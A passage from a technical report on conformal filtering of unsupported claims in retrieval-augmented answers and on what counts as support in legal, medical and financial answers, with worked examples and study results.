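Nine calibration answers are too few for a 95 percent target. The formula gives k = ⌈9.5⌉ = 10, but there is no tenth-smallest cut among the nine, so the system would have to delete everything. A usable threshold requires k ≤ n, which means n ≥ 1/α − 1. A 95 percent target therefore needs at least 19 calibration answers, and a 99 percent target needs at least 99.

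Even then, the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. With 19 answers, the 95 percent threshold is the highest of the 19 cuts. There is a 38 percent chance (0.95¹⁹) that all 19 fall within the lowest 95 percent of cuts in normal traffic, which would make the threshold too low. A developer who wants to be 95 percent sure that the chosen threshold meets the target needs 59 answers for a 95 percent target and 299 for a 99 percent target, the same numbers as for the error-free samples of claims described earlier.

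Mohri and Hashimoto saw this variation when they split 50 labelled answers in half 1,000 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points between splits. Some of that was noise, because each test half had only 25 answers.

### What the guarantee covers

For a new answer, the guarantee is:

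P(no unsupported claim remains) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee applies to whole answers, so it doesn't limit the share of claims that are unsupported. If 100 answers keep ten claims each and five answers fail, those five could contain one unsupported claim each (0.5 percent of all claims) or ten each (5 percent). Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a version that requires only a chosen fraction of an answer's remaining claims to be supported, but they found that relaxing the requirement this way gained little.

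The guarantee also applies only to the average across all questions, not to each topic separately. Suppose 80 percent of the pharmacy's questions are about doses and 20 percent are about drug interactions. If 99 percent of the dose answers and 79 percent of the interaction answers are free of errors, the average is 95 percent and the system meets its target. Ye, Pan and Li point out more generally in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* that a single threshold can be too loose for hard questions and too strict for easy ones.

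The labels alone determine what "unsupported" means. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled claims by hand, checking their truth with Google. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o label each claim using a reference answer and the retrieved documents. Neither method measures exactly faithfulness, so a developer who wants to guarantee faithfulness has to label claims against the retrieved context alone. The guarantee also assumes that the labels are correct.

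Both systems then use a language model to rewrite the remaining claims as readable prose, and the guarantee holds only if this step adds no claims. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that such rewriting can bring back fabricated claims, and proposes calibrating how the model samples its answers instead of filtering them afterwards.

### Separate calibration by group

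Feng and colleagues handle differences between topics by dividing the calibration answers into groups and repeating the procedure within each one. A new question gets the threshold of its group, and the guarantee holds for each group separately. The pharmacy would have one threshold for doses and a higher one for interactions.

Finer groups can't extend the guarantee to every individual question. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) cites proofs that no method can give a useful guarantee for each possible input from a finite sample without further assumptions. Each group also needs its own calibration answers. With a 99 percent target, the minimum is 99 per group, so five groups need at least 495. The system also has to identify the group correctly before it filters the answer. If it classifies an interaction question as a dose question, it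 applies a threshold that is too low.

In tests on five collections of medical questions, Feng and colleagues came close to the target in every group. They knew each question's group in advance, so misclassified questions were not a problem.

### Retention depends on the score and the answers

Mohri and Hashimoto scored each claim by counting how many of five additional answers from the same model contained it. Removing low-scoring claims raised the share of GPT-4's biographies that were fully correct from under a third to about 80 percent, but removed about half of the claims. For questions people typed into Google, it raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims.

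Conformal-RAG scores a claim c by comparing each retrieved document d with both the claim and the question x:

s(c) = max over d of cos(x, d) × cos(c, d)

If every product is negative, the score is zero. On biographies with an 85 percent target, Conformal-RAG deleted 8.9 percent of claims, whereas filtering by a model's own confidence, without retrieval, deleted 86.8 percent. The score probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Feng and colleagues observe that a model with retrieved documents makes fewer false claims before any filtering, and a filter with few false claims to remove will keep most claims under almost any score.

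Like other embedding scores, this one measures similarity of topic instead of support, and it can delete useful caveats. One test question asked how soon someone can take Tylenol after a cocktail. At a 75 percent target, the threshold was 0.257. The filter deleted a true claim that there is no exact waiting time, which scored 0.231, and kept a claim that a small amount of alcohol with the medicine is usually safe, which scored 0.472. Feng and colleagues count the deletion as a benefit because they consider the claim irrelevant, but someone who asks how long to wait may well want to know that no exact time exists.

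### Reliability through silence

An answer with no claims left has no unsupported claims, so the guarantee counts it as a success. Rehman and Yeh measured how much this matters in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (September 2026). Their systems searched up to three times, rewriting the query after each search, and filtered claims with the Conformal-RAG score. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini each answered 60 questions from HotpotQA, Natural Questions (the Google queries) and TriviaQA. Rehman and Yeh divided each set of 60 answers into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing in 100 different ways, and averaged the results.

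The table compares an 80 percent target with a 95 percent target. At the 95 percent target, 95.8 to 97.2 percent of answers had no unsupported claims left, compared with 55.6 to 76.0 percent without filtering. But filtering kept only 4.4 to 31.1 percent of claims, and only 9.7 to 51.4 percent of answers had any claims left.

| Model and questions | Answers with any claim left, 80% → 95% target | Claims kept at 95% | Non-empty answers fully supported, 80% → 95% target |
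|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 89% → 22% | 8% | 79% → 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 93% → 32% | 15% | 80% → 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 81% → 51% | 28% | 78% → 94% |
| GPT-4o mini, HotpotQA | 80% → 11% | 5% | 77% → 78% |
| GPT-4o mini, Natural Questions | 65% → 10% | 4% | 70% → 72% |
| GPT-4o mini, TriviaQA | 93% → 48% | 31% | 81% → 95% |

The guaranteed probability is the sum of two parts:

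P(no unsupported claim) = P(empty) + P(not empty) × P(fully supported, if not empty)

For GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, the reported averages imply that out of every 100 questions, about 90 got no answer, 6 got a fully supported answer and 4 got an answer with an unsupported claim. The system met its 95 percent target even though more than a third of the answers it would have shown contained an error. (The 72 percent in the table is higher than these counts imply because it weights all 100 splits equally, however few answers survived in each.) Raising the target from 80 to 95 percent made this system answer far less often, but the answers it did give were hardly more reliable. With the same model on TriviaQA, the higher target did improve reliability, and nearly half of the answers survived.

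The close match to the target is weak evidence of how the filter would perform in use, because the calibration and test answers came from the same 60 and so were exchangeable by design. With only 30 calibration answers, the 95 percent threshold is also just the highest of the 30 cuts, so one odd answer can set it. The same small models, both from 2024, wrote the answers and labelled the claims. Wrongly labelling a high-scoring claim as unsupported could raise the threshold and make the filter delete many good claims, so the losses may be overstated.

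Older models are only part of the explanation, according to a follow-up study, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, October 2026). The study let the model decide after each search whether to search again or stop, and tested GPT-6 Luna alongside Llama 3.1 8B. At the 95 percent target, 11 to 43 percent of the two models' claims remained after filtering, and 17 to 60 percent of their answers retained at least one claim. The table gives the results for GPT-6 Luna.

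| Questions | Target | Answers with any claim left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No filter | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| | 90% | 80% | 62% | 89% |
| | 95% | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| Natural Questions | No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| | 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% |
| | 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | No filter | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| | 90% | 74% | 70% | 89% |
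| | 95% | 51% | 43% | 96% |

Here the filter improved the answers that survived on all three datasets, but the last few percentage points of the guarantee required removing many more claims. On HotpotQA, raising the guarantee from 90 to 95 percent reduced the share of claims kept from 62 to 24 percent. With only 30 calibration answers, that step moves the threshold from the 28th smallest cutoff to the 30th, so a larger calibration set might show a smaller loss.

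The agentic system also compared each passage with the query that found it, instead of with the original question. This should help with passages like the one on Shirley Temple, but the two studies differ in several ways, so they can't show whether it made a difference.

### Measuring whether filtered answers are useful

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, a different group from the one behind TRIVIA+, propose four measures to report alongside the guarantee:

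- **Non-empty rate:** the share of answers that keep at least one claim.
- **Non-vacuous empirical factuality:** the share of non-empty answers in which every remaining claim is supported.
- **Sufficient correctness:** the share of answers with enough correct information to answer the question, judged against a reference text.
- **Conditional sufficient correctness:** the share of answers that are still sufficient after filtering, among those that were sufficient before it.

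The last measure separates problems caused by the filter from failures of the model that wrote the answer. In the worked example, filtering to the 90 percent target left only "one or two tablets at a time" and "with food". If the user had asked how many tablets they could take in a day, the filtered answer would be non-empty and fully supported but no longer sufficient.

Chen and colleagues tested filtering on biographies, mathematics problems and Natural Questions. They always gave the answering model a suitable reference text so that poor retrieval could not affect the results. At high targets, many answers were still empty, and every scoring method they compared on biographies kept few of the true claims.

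GPT-5 nano labelled the claims. In a check on 200 of them, it agreed with one graduate student 76.5 percent of the time and with another 77.0 percent, while the students agreed with each other 73.0 percent of the time, so the model was about as good as one more student. But when annotators disagree on about a quarter of claims, a 95 percent guarantee depends heavily on whose labels the developer uses.

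The choice of scorer matters more than its size. On biographies, an entailment model with 184 million parameters matched or beat language models asked to rate each claim. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as one with 32 billion. When a language model did the scoring, numerical ratings worked better than yes-or-no answers, and averaging several runs helped. The language models had an advantage on mathematics, where they kept more of the true claims.

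Chen and colleagues report that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, uses more than 100 times as much computation as the entailment model. Their own estimates for a single run imply a ratio of about 29, or about 306 for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Some of their tests averaged five runs of gpt-oss-20b, which would raise its ratio to almost 150 and may explain the difference. By any of these estimates, a small entailment model needs little enough computation to run on every claim, so it is worth trying before paying for a large scorer.

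### When traffic changes

The guarantee depends on new answers resembling the calibration answers, and Chen and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. They set thresholds using GPT-4 claims labelled by Mohri and Hashimoto, then applied them to answers from small open models. The share of fully supported answers often fell below the target, especially at high targets and on mathematics. Some entailment scorers met the target with one model while deleting many true claims, but missed it with other models. People had labelled the calibration claims, whereas GPT-5 nano labelled the test claims, so it is hard to separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the labelling standard.

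They also replaced 10, 25 or 50 percent of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. They used only false claims that GPT-5 nano judged it might have written. The share of fully supported answers dropped sharply, partly because replacing 10 percent of claims at random puts at least one false claim in about 65 percent of ten-claim answers. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty. If the calibration set contained too few false claims, the share stayed below the target, so a developer would have to know the rate of such errors in advance.

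The planted claims were an artificial test, but ordinary changes in what people ask also weaken the guarantee. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the mix of questions over 2,000 steps with a 90 percent target. The standard filter reached only 81 to 83 percent on medical questions and about 88 percent on biographies. It also stayed below the target on real user prompts when calibrated on the earlier half and tested on the later half.

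CoFact corrects for this by giving more weight to calibration answers that resemble current traffic. In the nine-answer example, suppose the answers with the two highest cuts, 0.62 and 0.91, were about drug interactions, and such questions become three times as common relative to the rest. Each then counts three times, which raises the threshold for the 80 percent target from 0.62 to 0.91. CoFact estimates the weights continuously from incoming questions and answers, without new labels. It reached 89 to 90 percent on the medical questions, but kept about 72 percent of claims, compared with 91 percent for the standard filter. On the real prompts, it took about 150 steps to get close to the target.

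Hu and colleagues also tested an existing method that adjusts the threshold by group. It reached about 94 percent on the medical questions while keeping no more than 40 percent of claims, and it reached only about 72 percent on biographies. Grouping by topic therefore does not replace tracking changes in traffic.

CoFact assumes that the mix of questions and answers changes but the correct label for a given question and answer does not. That assumption can fail in RAG. If the manufacturer lowers the daily limit from eight tablets to six, the same question and answer need a different label, and reweighting the old labels won't reveal the change. The method also can't handle kinds of question that never appeared in the calibration set.

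Technical changes can have the same effect even when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets, varying temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory. Changing either setting after calibration can shift the scores, so tests that keep the settings fixed substantially overstate how reliable the system will be in use.

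Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, used conformal prediction to choose which retrieved passages to keep. This improved answer quality by up to 6 percent on some datasets, but they warn that the guarantee does not hold in general, because it requires exchangeability, which depends on how the retriever works.

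### Whether the guarantee is worth having

With conformal filtering, a developer chooses an acceptable error rate for whole answers and derives a threshold from it. The method works with any model and any verifier. Unlike a threshold based on expected harm, it doesn't require calibrated probabilities or an estimate of harm. It also handles errors that cluster within an answer, because each calibration answer contributes only one cutoff score, however many mistakes it contains.

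Changing traffic is a problem for every threshold that a developer chooses from labelled data, so it doesn't favour the other methods. But it does mean that the guarantee may no longer hold if the questions, documents or settings have changed since calibration. Empty answers are a more serious objection to this method in particular, because users judge a system by the answers they see, and the guarantee doesn't limit the error rate among those.

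A developer can measure that rate directly by fixing the threshold and then labelling a fresh sample of non-empty answers. Again, 59 answers without an error would show that the rate is below 5 percent. With GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, where 17 percent of answers were non-empty at the 95 percent target, collecting 59 would take about 340 questions. If the sample fails the test, raising the target may only produce more empty answers, as it did for GPT-4o mini on the same questions. A verifier that separates supported from unsupported claims more clearly would allow a lower threshold for the same target and so keep more of each answer.

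## What counts as support in law, medicine and finance

The thresholds and guarantees described so far depend on labels, so they hold only for the labellers' definition of support. In law, medicine and finance, a passage can match a claim and still not justify it. The passage may give a legal rule that applies to other parties, an adult dose that would be dangerous for a child, or a revenue figure from the wrong quarter. A verifier that checks only for matching text can accept the claim in each case.

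### Legal warrant

Suppose someone loses a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The search returns Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), which sets a 30-day limit, and the model answers "yes". But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A user who asks on day 40 might give up a valid appeal.

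Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, use this example to argue that legal answers need a stricter test than faithfulness. A claim has legal warrant if the authority behind it meets five conditions:

- It exists.
- It applies in the relevant jurisdiction and to the facts of the case.
- It is current on the date in question.
- It has the status that the answer gives it. A dissent or an agency's FAQ page, for example, is not binding law.
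- It supports the proposition.

Whether a source supports an answer depends on the user's situation as well as the text. The same answer with the same citation would have been correct if the opponent had been a private company.

A faithfulness score tests only the last condition, and only against the passages the search returned. If the search missed Rule 4(a)(1)(B), a verifier reading those passages cannot find the exception. A legal retrieval system therefore has to retrieve exceptions along with the rules they limit, and store the jurisdiction, date and status of each passage.

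Taranukhin and Shwartz propose seven labels. "Direct support" and "inferential support" (a step through a definition or an exception, for instance) both correspond to "supported". "Contradiction" and "no address" correspond to "contradicted" and "not mentioned". The other three have no equivalent in the usual scheme:

- **Partial support:** the source supports a narrower claim, as when a general deadline has an exception for federal agencies.
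- **Out of scope:** the source does not apply because of its jurisdiction, date or status.
- **Unsettled:** valid authorities conflict, or none of them decides the question.

Annotators apply these labels only to consequential claims, those whose truth could change what a user does about a deadline, a right or a legal risk. A definition counts as consequential only if the answer uses it to support advice.

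Taranukhin and Shwartz tried the labels on six questions, including the appeal against the agency, a question about an overruled abortion standard and a housing question that didn't specify a location. They wrote three answers to each question, for a total of 18 answers and 42 pairs of claims and authorities. The answer counts in the table are based on the labels in the paper's appendix.

| Kind of answer | Real, relevant source | Full warrant | Suitable response |
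|---|---|---|---|
| States the usual rule without conditions | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Refuses, with a general caution | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| States what the law supports and asks for missing facts | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

A check that sources exist and are relevant would pass all 18 answers. The refusals have full warrant because they claim almost nothing, the same weakness that lets a very short answer score 1.00 for faithfulness. Taranukhin and Shwartz chose the questions to expose these gaps and wrote the answers themselves, so the pilot shows that the labels can differ but doesn't measure how often real systems fail. They accept that their case would be weaker if warrant rarely changed the results of existing tests.

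### Weighting legal claims by risk

The proposal has three levels of risk. Low-risk claims are background that is unlikely to change what the user does. Medium-risk claims may affect planning or the preparation of documents. High-risk claims concern matters such as deadlines, eligibility, custody, detention and immigration status. An answer's error is the share of the total weight that belongs to claims without warrant. This works like the harm-weighted share described earlier, with warrant as the test. The paper leaves the numerical weights to benchmark designers and legally trained reviewers. Because the error is a weighted average, an answer that gives a wrong deadline can still have a low error if it contains enough correct claims.

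Taranukhin and Shwartz prevent this dilution with a veto. On a high-risk question, an answer that presents an unsupported deadline or eligibility rule as settled law scores zero for response suitability, whatever else it contains.

They estimate that labelling a benchmark of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 expert hours, and that hard questions could take longer. They also expect lawyers to disagree about some labels, and recommend recording the disagreement instead of forcing a single verdict.

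### Errors that legal verifiers accept

An early benchmark came from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw. In *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems*, Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues (2024) collected 573 research questions and GPT-4 answers that legal professionals had checked against the retrieved text. They had GPT-4o make small changes to the answers. In one original answer, the duty to preserve evidence ended when the litigation was resolved or the party no longer expected litigation. In GPT-4o's version, it ended when the party resolved the case or filed a motion to dismiss.

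The best method reached a macro-F1 of 0.8. Factual inaccuracies were the most common of six error types, which also included procedural errors, misattributions and wrong terminology. GPT-4o inserted the errors by departing from the retrieved text, so the benchmark couldn't measure whether a verifier can detect an authority that is reported faithfully but is out of date or doesn't apply.

A verifier has a harder task when a lawyer cites a real case for a point it does not support. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from legal briefs and altered some of them. When the altered citation pointed to an unrelated case, models caught 93 to 100 percent of the errors. When only the page number changed within the same case, they caught 37 to 61 percent in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs.

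In one example, a quotation about analysing statements "in context" came from page 364 of a case about the Trump Taj Mahal casino. Verma changed the citation to page 371, which discusses competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation and invented a sentence that the page supposedly contained. About two thirds of the missed errors Verma examined came with a confident but false explanation of this kind, so a model's stated reasons are a poor guide for a reviewer.

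Verma then tried a stricter prompt, telling the model to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. The table shows how four of the 14 model configurations did on court opinions.

| Model | Wrong pages caught, normal → strict prompt | Valid citations flagged, normal → strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% → 67.7% | 11.0% → 13.7% |
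| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% → 73.2% | 13.1% → 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% |

Verma concludes that the prompt made models more suspicious of every citation instead of more selective. That describes Gemini 2.5 Flash fairly well, but Claude Opus 4.6 caught 15 percentage points more errors while its false alarm rate rose by one point. The true catch rates may be slightly higher than reported, because some of the altered pages may support the claim by chance.

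An ordinary text search could find many of these errors without a language model. Most of the wrong-page examples included a direct quotation, and in 92 percent of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were absent from the cited page. The search would need to allow for ellipses, bracketed changes and scanning errors, or it would also flag valid quotations.

Checking that a source is still in force is a separate problem. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested it on internet standards, which replace one another much as laws do. They gave each judge model an answer that cited a replaced standard, along with summaries of the old and new documents. Some prompts also included a line from a record of replacements. For 24 of the 48 replacements, they deleted the link from the record, so the old document appeared to be in force.

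| Judge | Caught from the two texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Adding the record made every judge worse at finding errors that the record had missed. When warned that the record was incomplete, the first three models again caught most of the errors they had started missing, but they also went back to raising false alarms about older documents that a newer one had updated without replacing. With a complete record, the judges caught nearly every replaced document, but a simple lookup would have done the same.

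The numbers may differ for legal texts, but registers of amendments also have gaps. A sensible design is to run the register lookup and the model's reading of the texts separately, then send disagreements to a person. If the model sees the lookup result first, its reading may add almost nothing.

### Measured errors in legal research systems

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the commercial tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries, and *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports 43 percent for GPT-4 alone. LexisNexis had promised only that its linked citations would be free of hallucinations. That promise covers the first condition of warrant, that the source exists. An answer can meet that condition and still misstate what the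 source decided.

A newer test, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), measures how accurately tools survey state law, a task for which vendors advertise large time savings. It uses 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance across the 50 US states, with reference answers from a compilation that government lawyers spend more than six months preparing. Lexis+ AI was 64 percent accurate, Westlaw AI 58 percent, and STARA, a research tool, 83 percent.

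The published error counts imply that the correct answer was "yes" for about 40 percent of the questions. Always answering "no" would have been about 60 percent accurate, which is better than Westlaw AI and close to Lexis+ AI. The paper reports 50 percent accuracy for a baseline that always answers "yes", which doesn't fit those counts. Westlaw AI found 91 percent of the provisions that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI found only 29 percent of the provisions. In one case, Westlaw AI cited unrelated sections as evidence that Alaska could deduct food stamp debts from unemployment payments.

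The answer key had errors too. Afane and colleagues checked STARA's apparent mistakes and found that many were provisions the government lawyers had missed. After correction, STARA's accuracy was 92 percent. They didn't make the same corrections for the commercial tools, so only the uncorrected scores are comparable. Some of the researchers had helped build STARA.

Neither study reports faithfulness scores claim by claim. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) does so for eight systems, using 149 questions on the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and 168 on a national civil code in French. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicts or doesn't support it. The table shows some of the results.

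| System | Law | Claims per answer | Hallucinated claims | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, keyword search | GDPR | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5, embedding search | GDPR | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, embedding search | GDPR | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5, keyword search | Civil code | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5, embedding search | Civil code | 6.2 | 4.9% | 22.0% |

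When GPT-5 answered questions about the GDPR, changing the search method nearly quadrupled the share of hallucinated claims. With keyword search, 30 of its 149 answers contained a hallucinated claim, and half of those 30 answers contained exactly one. A reader would therefore often find one unsupported statement among about 17 supported ones.

Das and colleagues also report a stricter count that includes only contradicted claims, so it should never exceed the broader count of all hallucinated claims. Yet for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, 16.6 percent of answers contained a contradicted claim, twice the 8.3 percent that contained any hallucinated claim. The two counts may compare claims with different reference texts. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the stricter figures are unreliable for estimating how many errors are serious.

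The general pattern held on 142 further questions written by legal experts. In that set, questions with a false premise produced high hallucination rates. A verifier can miss this kind of error if the answer never states the premise, because there is no claim to check.

### Professional duties to check AI output

Lawyers remain responsible for what they submit, whatever tool produced it. A public tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* has recorded AI hallucinations in 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* reports that the American Bar Association, in Formal Opinion 512, tells lawyers to verify all AI output. The State Bar of California has proposed a rule that would require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate.

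The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, updated its supervision guidance in June 2026 (*SRA Update*, 2026). The SRA's *Effective supervision* tells firms to subject AI-assisted work to "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement". An authorised person must remain ultimately responsible for the service.

The guidance also explains how much of a colleague's work a supervisor should read. The supervisor may need some awareness of every file in high-risk work, while a small sample may be enough for standardised, low-risk work. That sample should include work the colleague didn't ask the supervisor to check. The SRA wrote this about supervising people, but the same logic applies to a RAG system, because reviewers who see only the answers a verifier flags will never find the errors it misses.

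The Law Gazette reports that the SRA received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026. In August, the SRA published a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026). Under the notice, solicitors should be sure that every case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and advances their argument. Relying on an AI tool is no defence for putting false citations before a court. The SRA sets outcomes and leaves the method to firms. A firm may therefore use a verifier to direct its reviewers' attention, but a high faithfulness score does not fulfil the duty to check.

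### Splitting advice written for patients

In medicine, problems can begin when an answer is split into claims, before any claim is checked. Many splitting methods come from work on biographies, where most sentences state facts about one person. Advice to patients also contains conditions ("if the pain gets worse, you should call a doctor"), instructions ("start with small steps") and expressions of sympathy.

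*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence telling a patient that their doctors may recommend a specialist if tests are rare or uncommon. The *FActScore* prompt extracts "The tests are rare", which the answer never asserted, and "They may recommend that you see a specialist", which omits the condition. A verifier could reject the first claim, lowering the score of a sound answer, and accept the second because a claim that general matches many medical documents.

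The MedScore splitter uses a prompt with eight medical examples and instructions about these faults. It keeps conditions attached to the advice they limit, turns instructions into statements and leaves out sympathy and remarks about the conversation, such as "I spoke to your doctor". Huang and colleagues tested it on 300 answers based on doctors' replies to patients on Reddit. A language model had rewritten the replies to explain difficult terms and add sympathy.

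| Splitter | Claims per answer | Answers with no claims | Valid claims in three answers | Supported by the doctor's reply | Supported by retrieved medical texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FActScore* | 28.6 | 0% | 14 of 75 | 80.9% | 45.3% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 0% | 28 of 39 | 93.4% | 63.0% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 14.7% | 9 of 10 | 94.4% | 65.2% |

With the same answers and the same medical texts, the average score ranged from 45 to 65 percent depending on the tool that split the answers into claims. VeriScore produced the highest average partly because it extracted few claims, and it extracted none from one answer in seven. On the help page, that could leave a dose or a warning unchecked despite a high score.

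The doctor's reply column is the closest to a faithfulness score, because the model wrote each answer from that reply. Scores were lower when claims were checked against retrieved medical texts, mainly because the search often failed to find a passage that covered the claim.

The evidence for MedScore is promising but thin. Two annotators checked the validity of claims from only three answers, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.68. On a second set of informal answers from Yahoo, 63.4 percent of MedScore's claims came from text that people had marked as checkable, compared with 60.1 percent for *FActScore*, after a penalty for missed answers. This measure doesn't account for some faults, such as missing conditions.

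MedScore can also lose a warning. One Yahoo answer mentioned laxatives as a way to lose weight and then advised against them. MedScore extracted "Using laxatives is mentioned as a method for weight loss", without the advice against it. Anyone adapting a splitter for medical use should therefore check the claims against the original sentences, especially for lost conditions and negations.

### A tenfold overdose with a score of 0.96

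Even when an answer is split into claims perfectly, a dangerous medical error may hardly change the share of claims that are supported. Suppose the system retrieves an invented guideline that reads: "Children: 15 mg per kg of body weight per dose, at least six hours apart. Do not give to children with severe liver disease." A nurse asks about a child who weighs 12 kg, and the model writes an answer with 25 claims. The correct dose is 15 × 12 = 180 mg.

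| Version of the answer | Supported share |
|---|---|
| Correct | 25/25 = 1.00 |
| Gives the dose as 1,800 mg | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| Describes the medicine as safe in severe liver disease | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| Makes both errors | 23/25 = 0.92 |

Under a rule that requires 95 percent of claims to be supported, users would see both the answer with the tenfold overdose and the answer that reverses the contraindication (a condition in which a patient should not take the medicine). A separate safety error rate like the one in MedRAGChecker could reveal the reversed contraindication, but it would not count the overdose because it covers only claims about diseases and side effects.

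These scores also depend on the verifier judging every claim correctly. The guideline doesn't mention 180 mg, so a verifier that searches for the number could reject the correct dose, and one that looks for similar wording could accept 1,800 mg.

A dedicated check can extract the medicine, amount, unit, route, interval, maximum and patient group from each dosing claim, then compare each with the passage. It should calculate weight-based doses separately. For contraindications, it should check whether the passage says to give the medicine or withhold it, since the two instructions can use almost the same words. It should also list the contraindications in the passage and look for each one in the answer, because a faithfulness score can't detect a missing warning. An answer with any mismatch in a dose or contraindication should fail, regardless of its overall score.

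### Checking financial figures by recalculation

Financial answers often contain numbers that the model calculated, so they often raise the same problem as the 180 mg dose. Suppose the retrieved context is this extract from an invented company's filing, with amounts in thousands of dollars.

| | Third quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2025 | First nine months 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group revenue | 48,200 | 41,900 | 139,500 |
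| Group operating costs | 39,100 | 34,800 | 114,300 |
| Revenue in Europe | 12,600 | 11,900 | 36,800 |

The next table shows five wrong claims that a model could write from it.

| Error | Claim | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Group revenue was $139.5 million in the third quarter | That is the nine-month total; the quarter's revenue was $48.2 million |
| Unit | Group revenue was $48.2 billion in the third quarter | The table is in thousands, so the figure is $48.2 million |
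| Entity | Group revenue rose 5.9 percent from a year earlier | That is the growth in Europe |
| Arithmetic | Group revenue rose 13.1 percent from a year earlier | The model divided the increase by the new figure instead of the old one |
| Kind of change | The operating margin rose 1.9 percent | It rose 1.9 percentage points, from 16.9 to 18.9 percent |

All five claims look well supported because they use figures from the filing or results calculated from them. The correct growth in group revenue is (48,200 − 41,900) / 41,900, or 15.0 percent, which does not appear in the filing. A verifier has to find the right two cells and do the division before it can judge the correct claim or the wrong ones.

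The tests described earlier suggest that many verifiers cannot do this reliably. ThinknCheck was barely better than guessing on claims that required a calculation, and even o1 scored much lower on CoverBench, which includes financial tables, than it did overall. Ragas sometimes rejected correct arithmetic, which would penalise a financial answer for the analysis the user asked for.

A program can do the arithmetic instead:

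1. A language model converts the claim into a structured query: the company or segment, the measure, the periods and the operation. For the growth claim, this is group revenue, third quarter of 2026 against third quarter of 2025, percentage change.
2. The system finds the matching cells by their row and column labels and records where they are.
3. A program converts the figures to the same unit and currency and performs the calculation.
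4. The program compares the result with the claim, allowing for rounding.

The first two steps should hide the claimed result from the model that chooses the cells. A table with 20 figures yields 380 percentage changes, one for each ordered pair, so several may come close to any plausible claim. If the model is given the claimed 5.9 percent, it may pick the European figures and confirm a false statement about the group.

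The allowance for rounding should match the precision of the claim. "15 percent" covers results from 14.5 to 15.5, while "15.0 percent" covers 14.95 to 15.05. Source figures may be rounded too. If a press release gives revenue as $48.2 million, up from $41.9 million, the true growth could be anywhere from about 14.8 to 15.3 percent. A claim of 15.2 percent would be compatible with the release, although the full filing shows it is wrong.

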